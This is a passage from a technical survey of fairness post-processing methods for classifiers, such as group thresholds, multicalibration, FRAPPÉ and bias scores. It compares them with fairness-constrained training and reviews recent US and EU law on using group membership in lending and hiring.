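The results were better for large image and text models. For a network that detects cancer in tissue images, the worst group's error fell from about 7 points to 2, with almost no loss of accuracy. For a model of product reviews, it fell from 9.4 to 4.7 points, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. On a dataset of online comments, plain isotonic regression did best, reducing the error from 6.0 to 3.2 points, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it to 4.3.

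Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying ordinary recalibration first. The multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and many settings gave no improvement. Holding back data for them also left less for training the base model. Reusing the training data avoided this, but on a credit dataset it often raised the worst group's error by 5 to 10 points. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites the finding that ordinary calibration can work better than holding out data for multicalibration, and attributes part of the difficulty to the way these algorithms repeatedly round scores into bands.

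*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a method from Meta, avoids both the rounding and the list of groups. It trains a series of small decision trees on people's attributes and the base model's scores, to find combinations of the two where the model is wrong and correct the scores there. Because each correction changes the scores, the method repeats the training in rounds and stops when the error on held-out data begins to rise. If the first round does not help, it leaves the base model unchanged.

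Post-processing usually has few parameters, which protects it from overfitting, but MCGrad can have many. With its default settings, each round can fit 94 trees with five end points each. On census income data it ran for 35 rounds, so it could have learned more than 16,000 numbers. It limits overfitting by requiring every end point to contain at least 160 people, and far more where scores are close to 0 or 1, because a small sample there may contain no positive cases by chance. A small intersectional group therefore cannot get its own correction.

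Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 datasets with logistic regression as the base model. It reduced calibration error for the worst group found among a very large set of combinations by 56% on average, compared with 1% for the original algorithm. On fewer than 15 groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54% and 36%, and an older tree-based method that needed the list of groups achieved 51%. MCGrad's advantage is therefore clearest when nobody has specified the groups.

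The gains also depended on the amount of data. They were 3% and 4% on the two smallest datasets (11,079 and 30,000 people) and reached 93% on one with 3.2 million. The measure exaggerates this pattern somewhat because it divides each group's error by what chance would produce, so an error of one percentage point counts for more in a larger dataset. This may also explain why these results look so much better than those of Hansen and colleagues, who reported errors in percentage points.

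Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. The results give companies a reason to adopt the method, but the tests measured overall predictive performance, not how well it protects identity groups.

### Broad groups and narrow ones: toxic comments

An organisation that adjusts only broad groups may still help the narrower groups inside them. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) tested this with older language models that detect toxic online comments. The data did not record who wrote the comments, so each group consisted of comments that mention a particular topic. The researchers fitted the adjustment to broad topics, partly because the narrower groups overlapped heavily and most made up well under 1% of the data each.

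Their method transformed the model's scores to reduce the equalised-odds gap between comments that mention a topic and comments that do not, and then applied a threshold. They fitted it to religion, race and gender separately, and measured the effect on narrower groups with at least 100 test comments. The table shows some of the results for the BERT model.

| Comments that mention | Gap before | Gap after |
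|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 18 points | 8 points |
| Christians | 10 points | 3 points |
| Muslims | 20 points | 11 points |
| Jews | 6 points | 6 points |
| Any race | 10 points | 9 points |
| Any gender | 10 points | 5 points |
| LGBT people | 15 points | 15 points |

Adjusting for religion as a whole narrowed the gap for comments about Christians and Muslims, but not for comments about Jews, where the gap was already small. The gap that remained for Muslims was larger than the one for religion overall. Baldini and colleagues conclude that the adjustment reduced the gaps without overly favouring any one group, and note that the groups it did not affect were mostly the smallest.

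The measurements are also least reliable for the smallest groups. Only about 8% of the comments in the dataset are toxic. If a group of 100 comments has the same share, its true positive rate depends on about eight of them and could easily be off by 16 points. Retraining a model with a different random seed also moved the gap for a whole topic by up to 5 points, so the one-point change for race means little. The drops for religion and Muslims are large enough to take seriously. If the measured gap for a small group stays at 6 points, the true gap could still have shrunk or grown.

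### Who decides which groups count

Baldini and colleagues argue that broad groups can be the right choice when the model has trouble with a whole topic. The gaps for comments about men and about women were almost equal before and after the adjustment, so splitting gender into separate groups would have helped little. They acknowledge that broad groups can hide how a model treats narrower ones.

Wang and colleagues worry more about what broad groups conceal. The American category "Asian Pacific Islander" began in the late 1960s as a political coalition and includes Hmong, Cambodian, Japanese and Indian people, whose circumstances differ greatly. "Other" may combine people who have nothing in common except that no other category fits them. Wang and colleagues trained several fairness methods on census data with broader and narrower versions of such categories. The level of detail that worked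 best varied by method and was hard to predict. They recommend using both experiments and subject knowledge to choose the categories for training, but evaluating the result on every group the data can identify.

That is sensible advice for post-processing too, because the bank can measure a group's error rates without having to adjust them. It could fit ten thresholds and still report results for fifty groups, provided it also reports how large a gap to expect by chance. It should choose the groups before it sees the results, because if it searches hundreds of combinations for the worst one, it will almost certainly find something alarming.

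The data cannot determine which groups belong on the list. Hansen and colleagues point out that any imperfect model fails at least one group, the people it gets wrong, and that requiring good scores for that group means requiring a perfect model. They therefore restricted their own lists to attributes that practitioners might consider sensitive. Tax and colleagues argue that practitioners often have no settled list, and that laws and policies change the one they have. MCGrad needs only the attributes that matter, but somebody must still choose them, and its trees will tend to select combinations with enough people to improve the overall score.

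Wang and colleagues also object to judging fifty groups only by the gap between the best and worst, since that gap doesn't show how the other 48 fare. In their census experiments, the groups with the lowest base rates also tended to have the lowest true positive rates, even after training with fairness constraints. A bank could keep every gap under 10 points and still have the lowest true positive rates fall on the same communities each time.

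## How adjusted models compare with models trained to be fair

A bank that can retrain its model has to choose between adjusting the model's outputs (post-processing) and building fairness into the training. In tests on large census datasets, Cruz and Hardt found no advantage to building it into the training, though many researchers had assumed this would work better because training can change the whole model. Post-processing can still do much worse when the base model's outputs carry too little information.

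### Comparing methods at the same gap

Fairness methods differ in accuracy and in the gap they leave between groups, so a single result for each method is hard to interpret. The accuracy-fairness frontier gives the highest accuracy a method can reach at each gap. In the running example, the frontier for equalised odds is at 70% accuracy with no gap, 72.5% with a gap of 5 percentage points and 75% with a gap of 10.

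Suppose a vendor offers a rival model, trained to be fair, with 74% accuracy and a gap of 5 points. It beats the bank's adjusted model by 1.5 points. The fairness training may have produced a better trade-off, or the rival may have better scores.

Cruz and Hardt separate these explanations with a procedure called unprocessing. The bank takes the rival's scores and picks the group thresholds that give the lowest cost, with no limit on the gap. If the unprocessed rival reaches 78% accuracy and the bank's own model reaches 75%, the rival has better scores, and the bank can post-process them to whatever gap it wants. If the unprocessed rival reaches only 75%, better scores are a less likely explanation, and its lead at a 5-point gap is evidence for fairness training.

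Post-processing a fairness-trained model's scores to the gap between groups that it already has proves little. If the model makes its decisions with thresholds, post-processing can keep those decisions, so it cannot lower accuracy on the data used to fit the adjustment. A much harder test is to choose one model for its accuracy alone, post-process it, and see whether it can match every fairness-trained model at every gap.

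A fair comparison also has to measure lost performance the same way for every method and use a test set that wasn't used to fit or tune any of them. Confidence intervals show which differences could be due to chance. Researchers often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test set many times with replacement and measuring how much the results vary. With 1,000 test records, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a one-point lead could be due to chance. With 320,000 records, the standard error is below 0.1 points.

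Some researchers reduce the frontier to one number. Sakata and Fukuchi use the area it covers, measured from a reference point. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, measure the area above the accuracy of a model that gives everyone the same decision. They give small gaps extra weight, because otherwise an accurate but unfair model could score highly. A bank that knows how large a gap it will accept should compare the methods at that gap, since two frontiers can cross.

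### Cruz and Hardt's 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used five American census datasets with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and a medical survey with 49,075. They used each census dataset twice, once with the four largest racial groups and once with only white and black people, and the medical survey once, with three groups. This made 11 comparisons, with 1,000 models in each.

The models came from 20 combinations of methods, with 50 versions of each. Four combinations used an ordinary model alone: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks or logistic regression. The other 16 paired these models with two methods that alter the data and three that constrain the training. Each version had randomly chosen settings, so the search for good results from the competing fairness methods was thorough. Post-processing has no such settings to tune.

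For each comparison, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train all 1,000 models on the training data.
2. Unprocess every model on the adjustment set, and pick the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Post-process that model's scores for equalised odds, at permitted gaps one percentage point apart.
4. Measure these adjusted versions and the original 1,000 models on the test set.

In all 11 comparisons, the adjusted versions of the single chosen model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The methods that alter the data did poorly. The best of the other methods were FairGBM and exponentiated gradient, which both work during training. Exponentiated gradient trains a series of models on reweighted data and combines them. But the gap that constrained models left varied widely, whereas post-processing let the researchers set it more precisely.

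Unprocessing also showed that the underlying scores were similar. On the income task, the constrained models were less accurate than the ordinary ones but had smaller gaps. After unprocessing, the two kinds overlapped in both accuracy and gap, so most of the difference had come from the thresholds used to turn scores into yes-or-no decisions.

The result does not make fairness methods useless. In the comparisons with four groups, the most accurate scores often came from a model trained with one:

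| Census task | Records | Source of the most accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary gradient boosting |
| Health insurance | 1.1 million | Ordinary gradient boosting |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting, after removing correlations with race from the data |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting, with a training-time constraint |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting, after removing correlations with race from the data |

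On three of the five tasks, the best "unconstrained" model was a fairness-trained model with its constraint removed. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may benefit from using more computing power. Chance may also explain part of this result, because five of every six gradient boosting models used a fairness method. If all six kinds were equally accurate, the best model would usually be one of those five.

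The size of the gap depended heavily on the number of groups. On the income task, the gap at the highest accuracy was 38 points with four groups and 16 with two. On the other four tasks, it was below 10 points with two groups, and for employment and changes of address it was below 1. Such small gaps leave little for any method to correct, so those comparisons provide little evidence about which method is best.

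The evidence is strong for large tables of data with a few sizeable groups. Even with about 10,000 people for adjustment, the medical survey gave much less certain results than the census. The experiments did not include images, text or data with fifty small groups, and they covered only methods with usable public code.

### A case where adjustment fails

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed cases in which adjusting a finished model is far from optimal. One of these cases can be illustrated with 1,000 loan applicants in two new groups, H and J. The bank knows each applicant's group and whether their payment record is good. In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have a good record.

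| Group and record | Repay | Default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, good record | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| H, bad record | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| J, good record | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| J, bad record | 10 | 360 | 3% |

1. The bank trains a model that outputs only yes or no and makes as few errors as possible. Most people in H repay whatever their record, and most people in J default whatever theirs. The model therefore approves all of H and none of J, with an error rate of 10%.
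2. The true and false positive rates are both 100% in H and both 0% in J, which is the worst possible breach of equalised odds.
3. The bank tries to repair this by flipping decisions at random. Everyone in H has the same decision, so the bank can only give them all the same chance of a loan. The same applies to J.
4. Equalised odds then requires the same chance in both groups. Since half of all applicants repay, the error rate is 50% whatever that chance is.
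5. A model that used only the payment record would approve 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. It would satisfy equalised odds with an error rate of 20%.

The difference can be larger. If group membership predicted repayment with 99% accuracy and the payment record predicted it with 98% accuracy, the model trained to be fair would have an error rate of 2%, while the adjusted model's error rate would still be 50%.

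The failure disappears if the bank has accurate probabilities instead of decisions alone. With thresholds of 0.8 for H and 0.2 for J, it approves exactly the people with good records in each group. This agrees with the near-optimality theorem for group thresholds, which requires a score close to the true probability. The bank went wrong by letting the model discard the payment record before the adjustment.

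Probabilities do not help if a restriction on the model keeps it from using the payment record. In another of Woodworth and colleagues' cases, the model can use only one feature. Training selects group membership, the better predictor, and the model gives everyone in H a score of 0.9 and everyone in J a score of 0.1. These scores are calibrated within each group, but no adjustment can use them to tell repayers from defaulters in the same group. With a fairness constraint, training would have selected the payment record instead.

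Cruz and Hardt looked for such failures in their data and found none. They suggest that gradient boosting on tabular data produces scores close enough to the true probabilities for post-processing to work well.

### When to retrain

The bank can check for this problem by drawing each group's ROC curve. If one group's curve lies close to the diagonal, the scores carry little information about that group, and changing the thresholds cannot add any. Comparing the base model with a more flexible one on the same data would show whether the features contain information the base model does not use.

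If the old model produced only decisions, used too few features, or was trained with the hinge loss, the bank can train a better model for accuracy, without a fairness constraint, and then adjust its scores. With the hinge loss, which is standard for support vector machines, the best unrestricted model produces only decisions, so adjusting it fails in the same way in the example of H and J.

A fairness constraint during training is the better choice when the model has to stay simple. Suppose loan officers need a scorecard with only five questions. Training for accuracy alone might select questions that mostly reveal an applicant's group. A fairness constraint can change which questions are selected, but post-processing can't, because it only adjusts the finished scorecard.

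Woodworth and colleagues propose combining fair training with post-processing. Their method trains a model with an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining gap between groups. They prove that this makes nearly the best possible use of limited data, but that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general.

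Combining the two approaches has helped less in practice. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derived a training-time method and a post-processing method from the same theory. On two tabular datasets, they trained a model until its fairness gap fell below a set level and then adjusted its outputs. The results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone, with slight improvements in some cases. They also tested both methods on celebrity photographs, but compared each only with others of its kind, so those tests do not show which kind works better on images.

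### Where post-processing lost

Post-processing does badly when a bank needs fair scores and not just fair decisions. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's software for group thresholds. On a census dataset of 1.1 million people, the scores of an unadjusted model had an area under the ROC curve of 81%. One training-time penalty kept the area at 81% under every limit on unfairness reported in the paper, while group thresholds reduced it to between 68% and 70%.

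This happened because a threshold turns a detailed score into a yes or no, which removes the ranking among the people approved. Exponentiated gradient works during training, but it also produces yes-or-no decisions and lost about as much. A method designed for scores, such as recalibration or a suitable training-time penalty, is therefore a better choice for a loan officer who needs to rank applicants.

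The order changed when Defrance and colleagues judged the decisions themselves. They required every group's approval rate to be within 10% of the overall rate, checking sex, age and race separately. Only group thresholds and exponentiated gradient met this limit. Group thresholds had an accuracy of 77.5% and exponentiated gradient about 50%, compared with 78.8% for the unadjusted model.

One study found a reason to doubt rankings based on accuracy alone. It trained models on people's guesses about how 856 students would perform at school, then tested them against both the guesses and the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness when judged against the guesses did worse when judged against the results. If a bank's records contain similar bias, the method that looks most accurate may reproduce the bias best. However, the dataset is small, and few others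 contain both kinds of label.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one popular tool for group thresholds on data about crime, income, law, lending, health and education. The study did not include models trained to be fair, but it shows when thresholds do no better than leaving a model unadjusted. In the 14 cases where the original gap in approval rates was above 20 percentage points, the thresholds narrowed the gap in 9. Five of the 14 used the same law school data, so the cases are not all independent.

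Very small groups explain four of the five failures. The COMPAS test set, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and a gap between the best and worst groups can depend entirely on them. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the thresholds narrowed the gap in all four cases.

The fifth failure came from fitting thresholds to the training data. A random forest had memorised the records of the students it was trained on, and the thresholds widened its gap from 24 to 36 points. When Narla fitted the thresholds to held-out students instead, the gap fell to less than 1 point. That figure is probably partly luck, because the dataset had only 395 students, but a similar reversal occurred on medical data with 15,830 people.

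Thresholds also widened the gap in three of the four cases where it began below 5 points. In agricultural lending, one model's gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points, but the tool had also changed the model's objective from ordinary accuracy to balanced accuracy. The share of businesses predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, which allowed much larger differences between groups. Narla acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of this change from the effect of the fairness constraint. A bank whose model is already close to parity should check that an adjustment helps before using it.

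### Classifiers built from language models

A company that rents a language model often cannot retrain it or see its internals. Xian and colleagues therefore prompt the model for a few probabilities and fit a fair classifier to them. On the Adult income data, they use four probabilities, one for each combination of sex and high or low income.

They compared these four numbers with the dataset's 97 original features and with the language model's embeddings, the thousands of internal numbers that represent each input. The same post-processing algorithm made the final decisions in every case, so the comparison tests how much information to give that algorithm. It does not compare post-processing with training-time constraints.

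With fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples, the four probabilities gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. With more data, their results stopped improving. The 97 features overtook them, and the embeddings eventually overtook both. Xian and colleagues attribute the early lead to the small number of inputs, which limits overfitting, and the later plateau to the information those inputs leave out. A company with plenty of labelled data and access to a model's internals would therefore lose accuracy by adjusting only the model's predictions.

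These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Better models should produce more informative probabilities, so the point at which other inputs outperform those probabilities may have changed since then.

### FRAPPÉ: turning training methods into corrections

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, offer a compromise between the two approaches. Their method leaves the base model alone and adds a learned correction to its output:

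new score = base score + correction(features)

For a classifier, the scores in this formula are log-odds, and the new score is converted back into a probability. The correction can use everything the bank knows about an applicant, such as income and credit history. The bank fits it by minimising:

difference between the new and base predictions + λ × unfairness penalty

The number λ sets the weight given to fairness. The penalty can come from any training-time method that adds a fairness penalty to its loss, so each of those methods has a post-processing version.

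Linear regression shows why this can give the same result as retraining. If the base model is the best least-squares fit and the new model uses the same features, then on the training data:

new model's mean squared error = base model's mean squared error + mean squared difference between their predictions

Because the base model's error is fixed, making the new model accurate is the same as keeping its predictions close to the base model's. Adding the same fairness penalty to either aim therefore gives the same new model. Ţifrea and colleagues prove a general version of this result that includes logistic regression. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in their experiments on tabular data, a linear correction to a network matched the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy achieved by the training-time methods from which the correction was derived.

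FRAPPÉ was also faster. On the Adult data, tracing a frontier took 85 minutes with one training-time method and 12 minutes with its FRAPPÉ version, including the time to train the base model.

FRAPPÉ sometimes did considerably better than FairProjection, a strong earlier post-processing method. With random forests as base models, it reduced violations of equalised odds by 32% to 53% more than FairProjection on four datasets, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%. This is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's findings, because an applicant's other details add nothing to a score that is already close to the true probability. When the score is poor, a correction that uses those details can recover some of the information the base model missed, which thresholds cannot do.

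A FRAPPÉ correction keeps only part of the protection against overfitting that comes from learning few numbers. A linear correction has a weight for each feature plus a constant, so with the 97 features that Xian and colleagues used for the Adult data, it would fit 98 numbers, far fewer than a neural network but many more than two thresholds. Bounds on sampling error for linear rules grow roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so the bank would need on the order of a hundred times as many people in each cell for an equally strong guarantee. The correction need not be linear, and a more complex one could overfit more.

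FRAPPÉ's advantage over retraining is clearest when few records include group membership. In tests on the Adult data, the training-time method overfitted its fairness penalty. Stopping the training early prevented this but made the predictions less accurate, and with very few group labels the method was little better than a simple rule that gave some people the favourable outcome at random. FRAPPÉ reached similarly small gaps between groups with much better accuracy, because its base model could learn from all the records and only the correction depended on the scarce group labels. The tests did not include group thresholds, which have even fewer numbers to fit but require the bank to know each new applicant's group.

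## When group membership is missing, wrong or restricted by law

Group thresholds, random flips, group recalibration and reject-option classification all require each new applicant's group, which a bank may not know. Applicants may leave the question blank, and old records may contain mistakes. American credit rules also generally stop lenders from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring home loans.

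### What wrong labels do to a correction

In the running example, thresholds of 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B give both groups a true positive rate of 80%. Suppose the bank has the wrong group for 20% of the people in each, and these mistakes have nothing to do with their scores. A good borrower from A whom the bank takes for a member of B faces the lower threshold, which 90% of A's repayers pass. A good borrower from B whom the bank takes for a member of A faces a threshold of 0.5, which only 60% of B's repayers pass. The true positive rates become:

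A: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 90% = 82%

B: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

The thresholds now leave a gap of 6 percentage points.

Wrong group labels in the adjustment set instead make the bank correct too little. Each recorded group contains people from both groups, so with a shared threshold of 0.5 the bank measures true positive rates of 76% and 64%. It tries to close a gap of 12 percentage points when the real gap is 20, and lowers B's threshold only to about 0.43.

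| Where 20% of the labels are wrong | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| New applicants only | 82% | 76% | 6 points |
| Adjustment set only | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 11 points |
| No correction at all | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

When both sets of labels are wrong, the bank's own figures show no gap. More records of the same quality would not reveal the problem, because it is not a sampling error.

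Errors in the group labels of the adjustment set affect small groups most. If A has 900 members and B has 100, and 10% of each have the wrong group label, the people recorded as B are 90 members of B and 90 members of A. If the true gap between the groups were 20 points, the bank would measure a gap of about 10.

### When equalising odds still helps

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied random flips fitted to wrong labels. They assume two groups, unlimited data and correct labels for new applicants. They prove that flipping cannot widen the gap in either error rate if two conditions hold:

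- Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, the model's decisions are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels.
- For repayers, and separately for defaulters, the share of A with the wrong label plus the share of B with the wrong label is at most 100%, and neither share is itself 100%.

If the mistake rates in the two groups add up to less than 100%, the method shrinks any existing gap. When the two rates are equal, it therefore does so at any rate below 50%.

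The running example meets both conditions. With 20% of the group labels wrong, flipping predictions lowers A's true positive rate from 80% to 67%, whereas with correct labels it would fall to 60%, the same as B's. A gap of 7 points remains, but the total error is 28.2% instead of 30%. The wrong labels make the model look fairer than it is, so the linear program changes less. Awasthi and colleagues prove that wrong labels never raise the error in a balanced case like this one. They usually found the same in other cases, and any exceptions were negligible.

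The first condition is the more worrying one. Suppose 100 of B's 250 good borrowers fall below the model's threshold, and the records wrongly place 75 of those 100 in A. Only 30% of B's good borrowers have the wrong label, so the second condition holds easily. But the recorded true positive rates are 62% for A and 86% for B. The bank would conclude that B had the higher rate and flip B's decisions, which would widen the true gap from 20 points to about 35.

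A bank can sometimes judge whether the condition is plausible. Awasthi and colleagues think it is plausible when the group label comes from a person's surname and the model uses income. A group label guessed from a postcode would be much riskier if the model also uses the postcode.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the method on the drug use records of 1,885 people. They guessed each person's gender from two personality scores and were wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the gap in true positive rates still fell from 8.5 to 7.6 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. They attribute this rise to the small sample, since the gap also rose when they used people's real gender. They fitted the flips to a third of the data, which included only about 100 non-users of each gender.

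### Guessing the group from other features

OxonFair, the threshold toolkit from Delaney and colleagues, can work without asking new applicants for their group. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train a second classifier to guess a person's group from their other features.
2. Sort the people in the adjustment set by guessed group, and try a threshold for each guessed group.
3. Measure the error rates of the true groups under each pair of thresholds.
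4. Keep the pair that performs best within the fairness limit.

The third step corrects for the wrong guesses. The thresholds have to be further apart than when the bank knows everyone's group, because some members of each group are given the wrong one. If guesses are wrong for 20% of each group in the running example, thresholds of about 0.57 for people guessed to be in A and 0.4 for people guessed to be in B bring both groups' true positive rates to 74%. The total error is about 26.4%, compared with 25% when group membership is known.

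For neural networks, Delaney and colleagues use the strength of the group guess instead of assigning each case to one group. One output of the network gives the usual score and another estimates the group, and both are weighted sums of the same internal features. Multiplying the second output by the thresholds and subtracting the result from the first therefore gives another weighted sum of those features, so a single output can replace both. The resulting network has the same structure as an ordinary one, with no visible step that handles group membership.

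This worked well on celebrity photographs, where gender is easy to guess. Averaged over 14 labels, the gap in true positive rates fell from 16.5 to 3.2 percentage points. It worked less well on short online posts, but it is unclear whether guessing the groups caused this, because using people's true groups did not reliably improve the results.

### Reversing decisions by bias score

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, do without thresholds for guessed groups. They give each decision a bias score, which is high when reversing the decision would narrow the gap a lot at little cost in accuracy. For demographic parity, the score for an approval is:

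bias score = (a/share of A − b/share of B)/(2q − 1)

Here a and b are the applicant's estimated chances of belonging to A and B, and q is the estimated chance that the decision is right. For a refusal, the formula has the opposite sign. If A has the higher approval rate, the bank reverses every decision whose bias score exceeds a cut-off.

Suppose the groups are equally large and the cut-off is 10. An applicant with a score of 0.55 and a 90% chance of belonging to A has a bias score of (1.8 − 0.2)/0.1 = 16, so the bank reverses the approval. With the same score and a 60% chance of belonging to A, the bias score is only 4 and the approval stands. The rule is equivalent to a score threshold that depends on the applicant's estimated probability of belonging to each group. The threshold is 0.58 for someone 90% likely to be in A, 0.5 for someone equally likely to be in either group, and 0.42 for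 someone 90% likely to be in B. If the bank knew everyone's group, the thresholds would be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the method would reduce to ordinary group thresholds.

For equal opportunity, a and b become the chances that the applicant both belongs to each group and will repay. Equalised odds needs two bias scores, one for repayers and one for defaulters, and the bank reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues prove that these rules are the most accurate possible if the estimated chances are correct and the bias scores vary continuously. Each additional attribute adds its own bias scores and weights.

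On one of the photograph tasks, the method reached 79.3% accuracy with an equalised-odds gap of 4.0 points. Hardt and colleagues' method, which used each person's recorded gender, had almost the same gap but only 71.7% accuracy. The photographs contain information that a rule based only on score and group cannot use.

The method also needs that information, which is a drawback for a bank that buys its scores. McConvey and colleagues tested six methods on a research model, under the limits a college would face if it had bought the model from a vendor. Five methods used only scores, groups and outcomes. The sixth needed the college's own student data to train stand-in models.

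### What the extra models do to the overfitting argument

Both alternatives fit as few numbers to the adjustment set as ordinary thresholds do, or fewer, but each relies on another model.

| Rule for two groups | Numbers fitted to the adjustment set | Extra model |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | 2 | None |
| Thresholds for guessed groups | 2 | Group |
| Bias score, demographic parity | 1 | Group |
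| Bias score, equal opportunity | 1 | Group and outcome together |
| Bias score, equalised odds | 2 | Group and outcome together |

The extra model can be large. For photographs, Chen and colleagues used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. For the Adult income data, they used a much smaller network with 108 inputs and eight hidden units, or about 900 weights.

Much of the protection against unfairness remains if the bank trains the extra model on people outside the adjustment set and knows the true groups of the people in it. The extra model is then a fixed rule, so its complexity doesn't affect the bound, for the same reason that the base model's doesn't. But each group's error rate now depends on two thresholds, because some members face one and some face the other. Applying the earlier bound to both parts of the group raises the limit on each error rate from 3.2 to 6.8 points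 with 2,500 people per cell. With more groups, each error rate depends on more thresholds.

The guarantee for accuracy is weaker than the one for the gap. Chen and colleagues prove that, however poor the extra model is, the gap exceeds its limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the size of the adjustment set. Their bound on lost accuracy has a further term that grows with the square root of the average error in the estimated chances. Leaving constants aside, an average error of 1 percentage point could reduce accuracy by about 10 points, and more adjustment data would not shrink that term.

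The experiments also show some overfitting. On COMPAS, with 1,056 people in the adjustment set, the gaps on test data were well above the limits. On the photographs, Chen and colleagues set a limit of 1 point for six tasks, but the gaps ranged from 1.7 to 4.0 points.

If the adjustment set contains only guessed groups, neither guarantee applies to people's true groups. A bank that cannot ask new applicants for their group therefore still needs a sample of people whose groups it knows.

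### American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (using a neutral practice that harms one group more without a sufficient business reason). Group thresholds reduce disparate impact but look like disparate treatment.

The U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended "race norming", a hiring practice in which employment services ranked candidates against others of their own race, much as the procedure for demographic parity does. The provision, at title 42, section 2000e-2(l) of the U.S. Code (2011), forbids employers to change candidates' scores on employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. These three prohibitions cover recalibration by group, group thresholds and flipped decisions respectively, with no exception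 for corrections that improve accuracy.

The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has described testing software that produces "job fit" scores as one kind of algorithmic hiring tool. This makes it harder for an employer who scores CVs with such software to argue that the model is not a "test".

Lending has no equally specific ban. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. A lower threshold for one race is hard to reconcile with that text. But the Act allows special purpose credit programmes, which can offer credit on different terms to groups with a documented need. These programmes were the most promising legal basis for separate standards.

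Federal policy has since moved against both disparate-impact claims and these programmes. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then rewrote Regulation B, which implements the credit act, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) describes the change as carrying out executive-order mandates. The new rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, removes disparate impact from the regulation. It also prohibits or restricts special purpose programmes that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains.

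Other agencies followed in August. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*), and seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose programmes.

The legal position could still change. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In credit, it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit to overturn the rule, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending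 Protections* (2026).

None of this makes group thresholds lawful. Ending disparate-impact enforcement removes a legal reason to close gaps between groups, but disparate treatment is still banned.

### European law

In European law, whether an organisation may process data on people's group membership is a separate question from whether it may use that data to treat them differently.

The law on using sensitive data to correct bias became more permissive in July 2026. Data protection law gives special protection to data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not to sex or age. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems, usually their developers, use specially protected data to correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*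 (2026) replaced that rule with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. A bank that buys its model and can adjust only the outputs can now rely on this permission too.

The permission applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, and it has six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
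- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit auditing a model or fitting its thresholds better than applying the thresholds every day. A bank can fit thresholds on a protected set of records and then delete the sensitive data, but to apply them it needs every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it uses the model. It could argue that each decision is part of correcting the bias, though the duty to delete the data suggests that the correction should be temporary. Guessing ethnic origin is unlikely to avoid the issue, since the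 EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can have the same protection.

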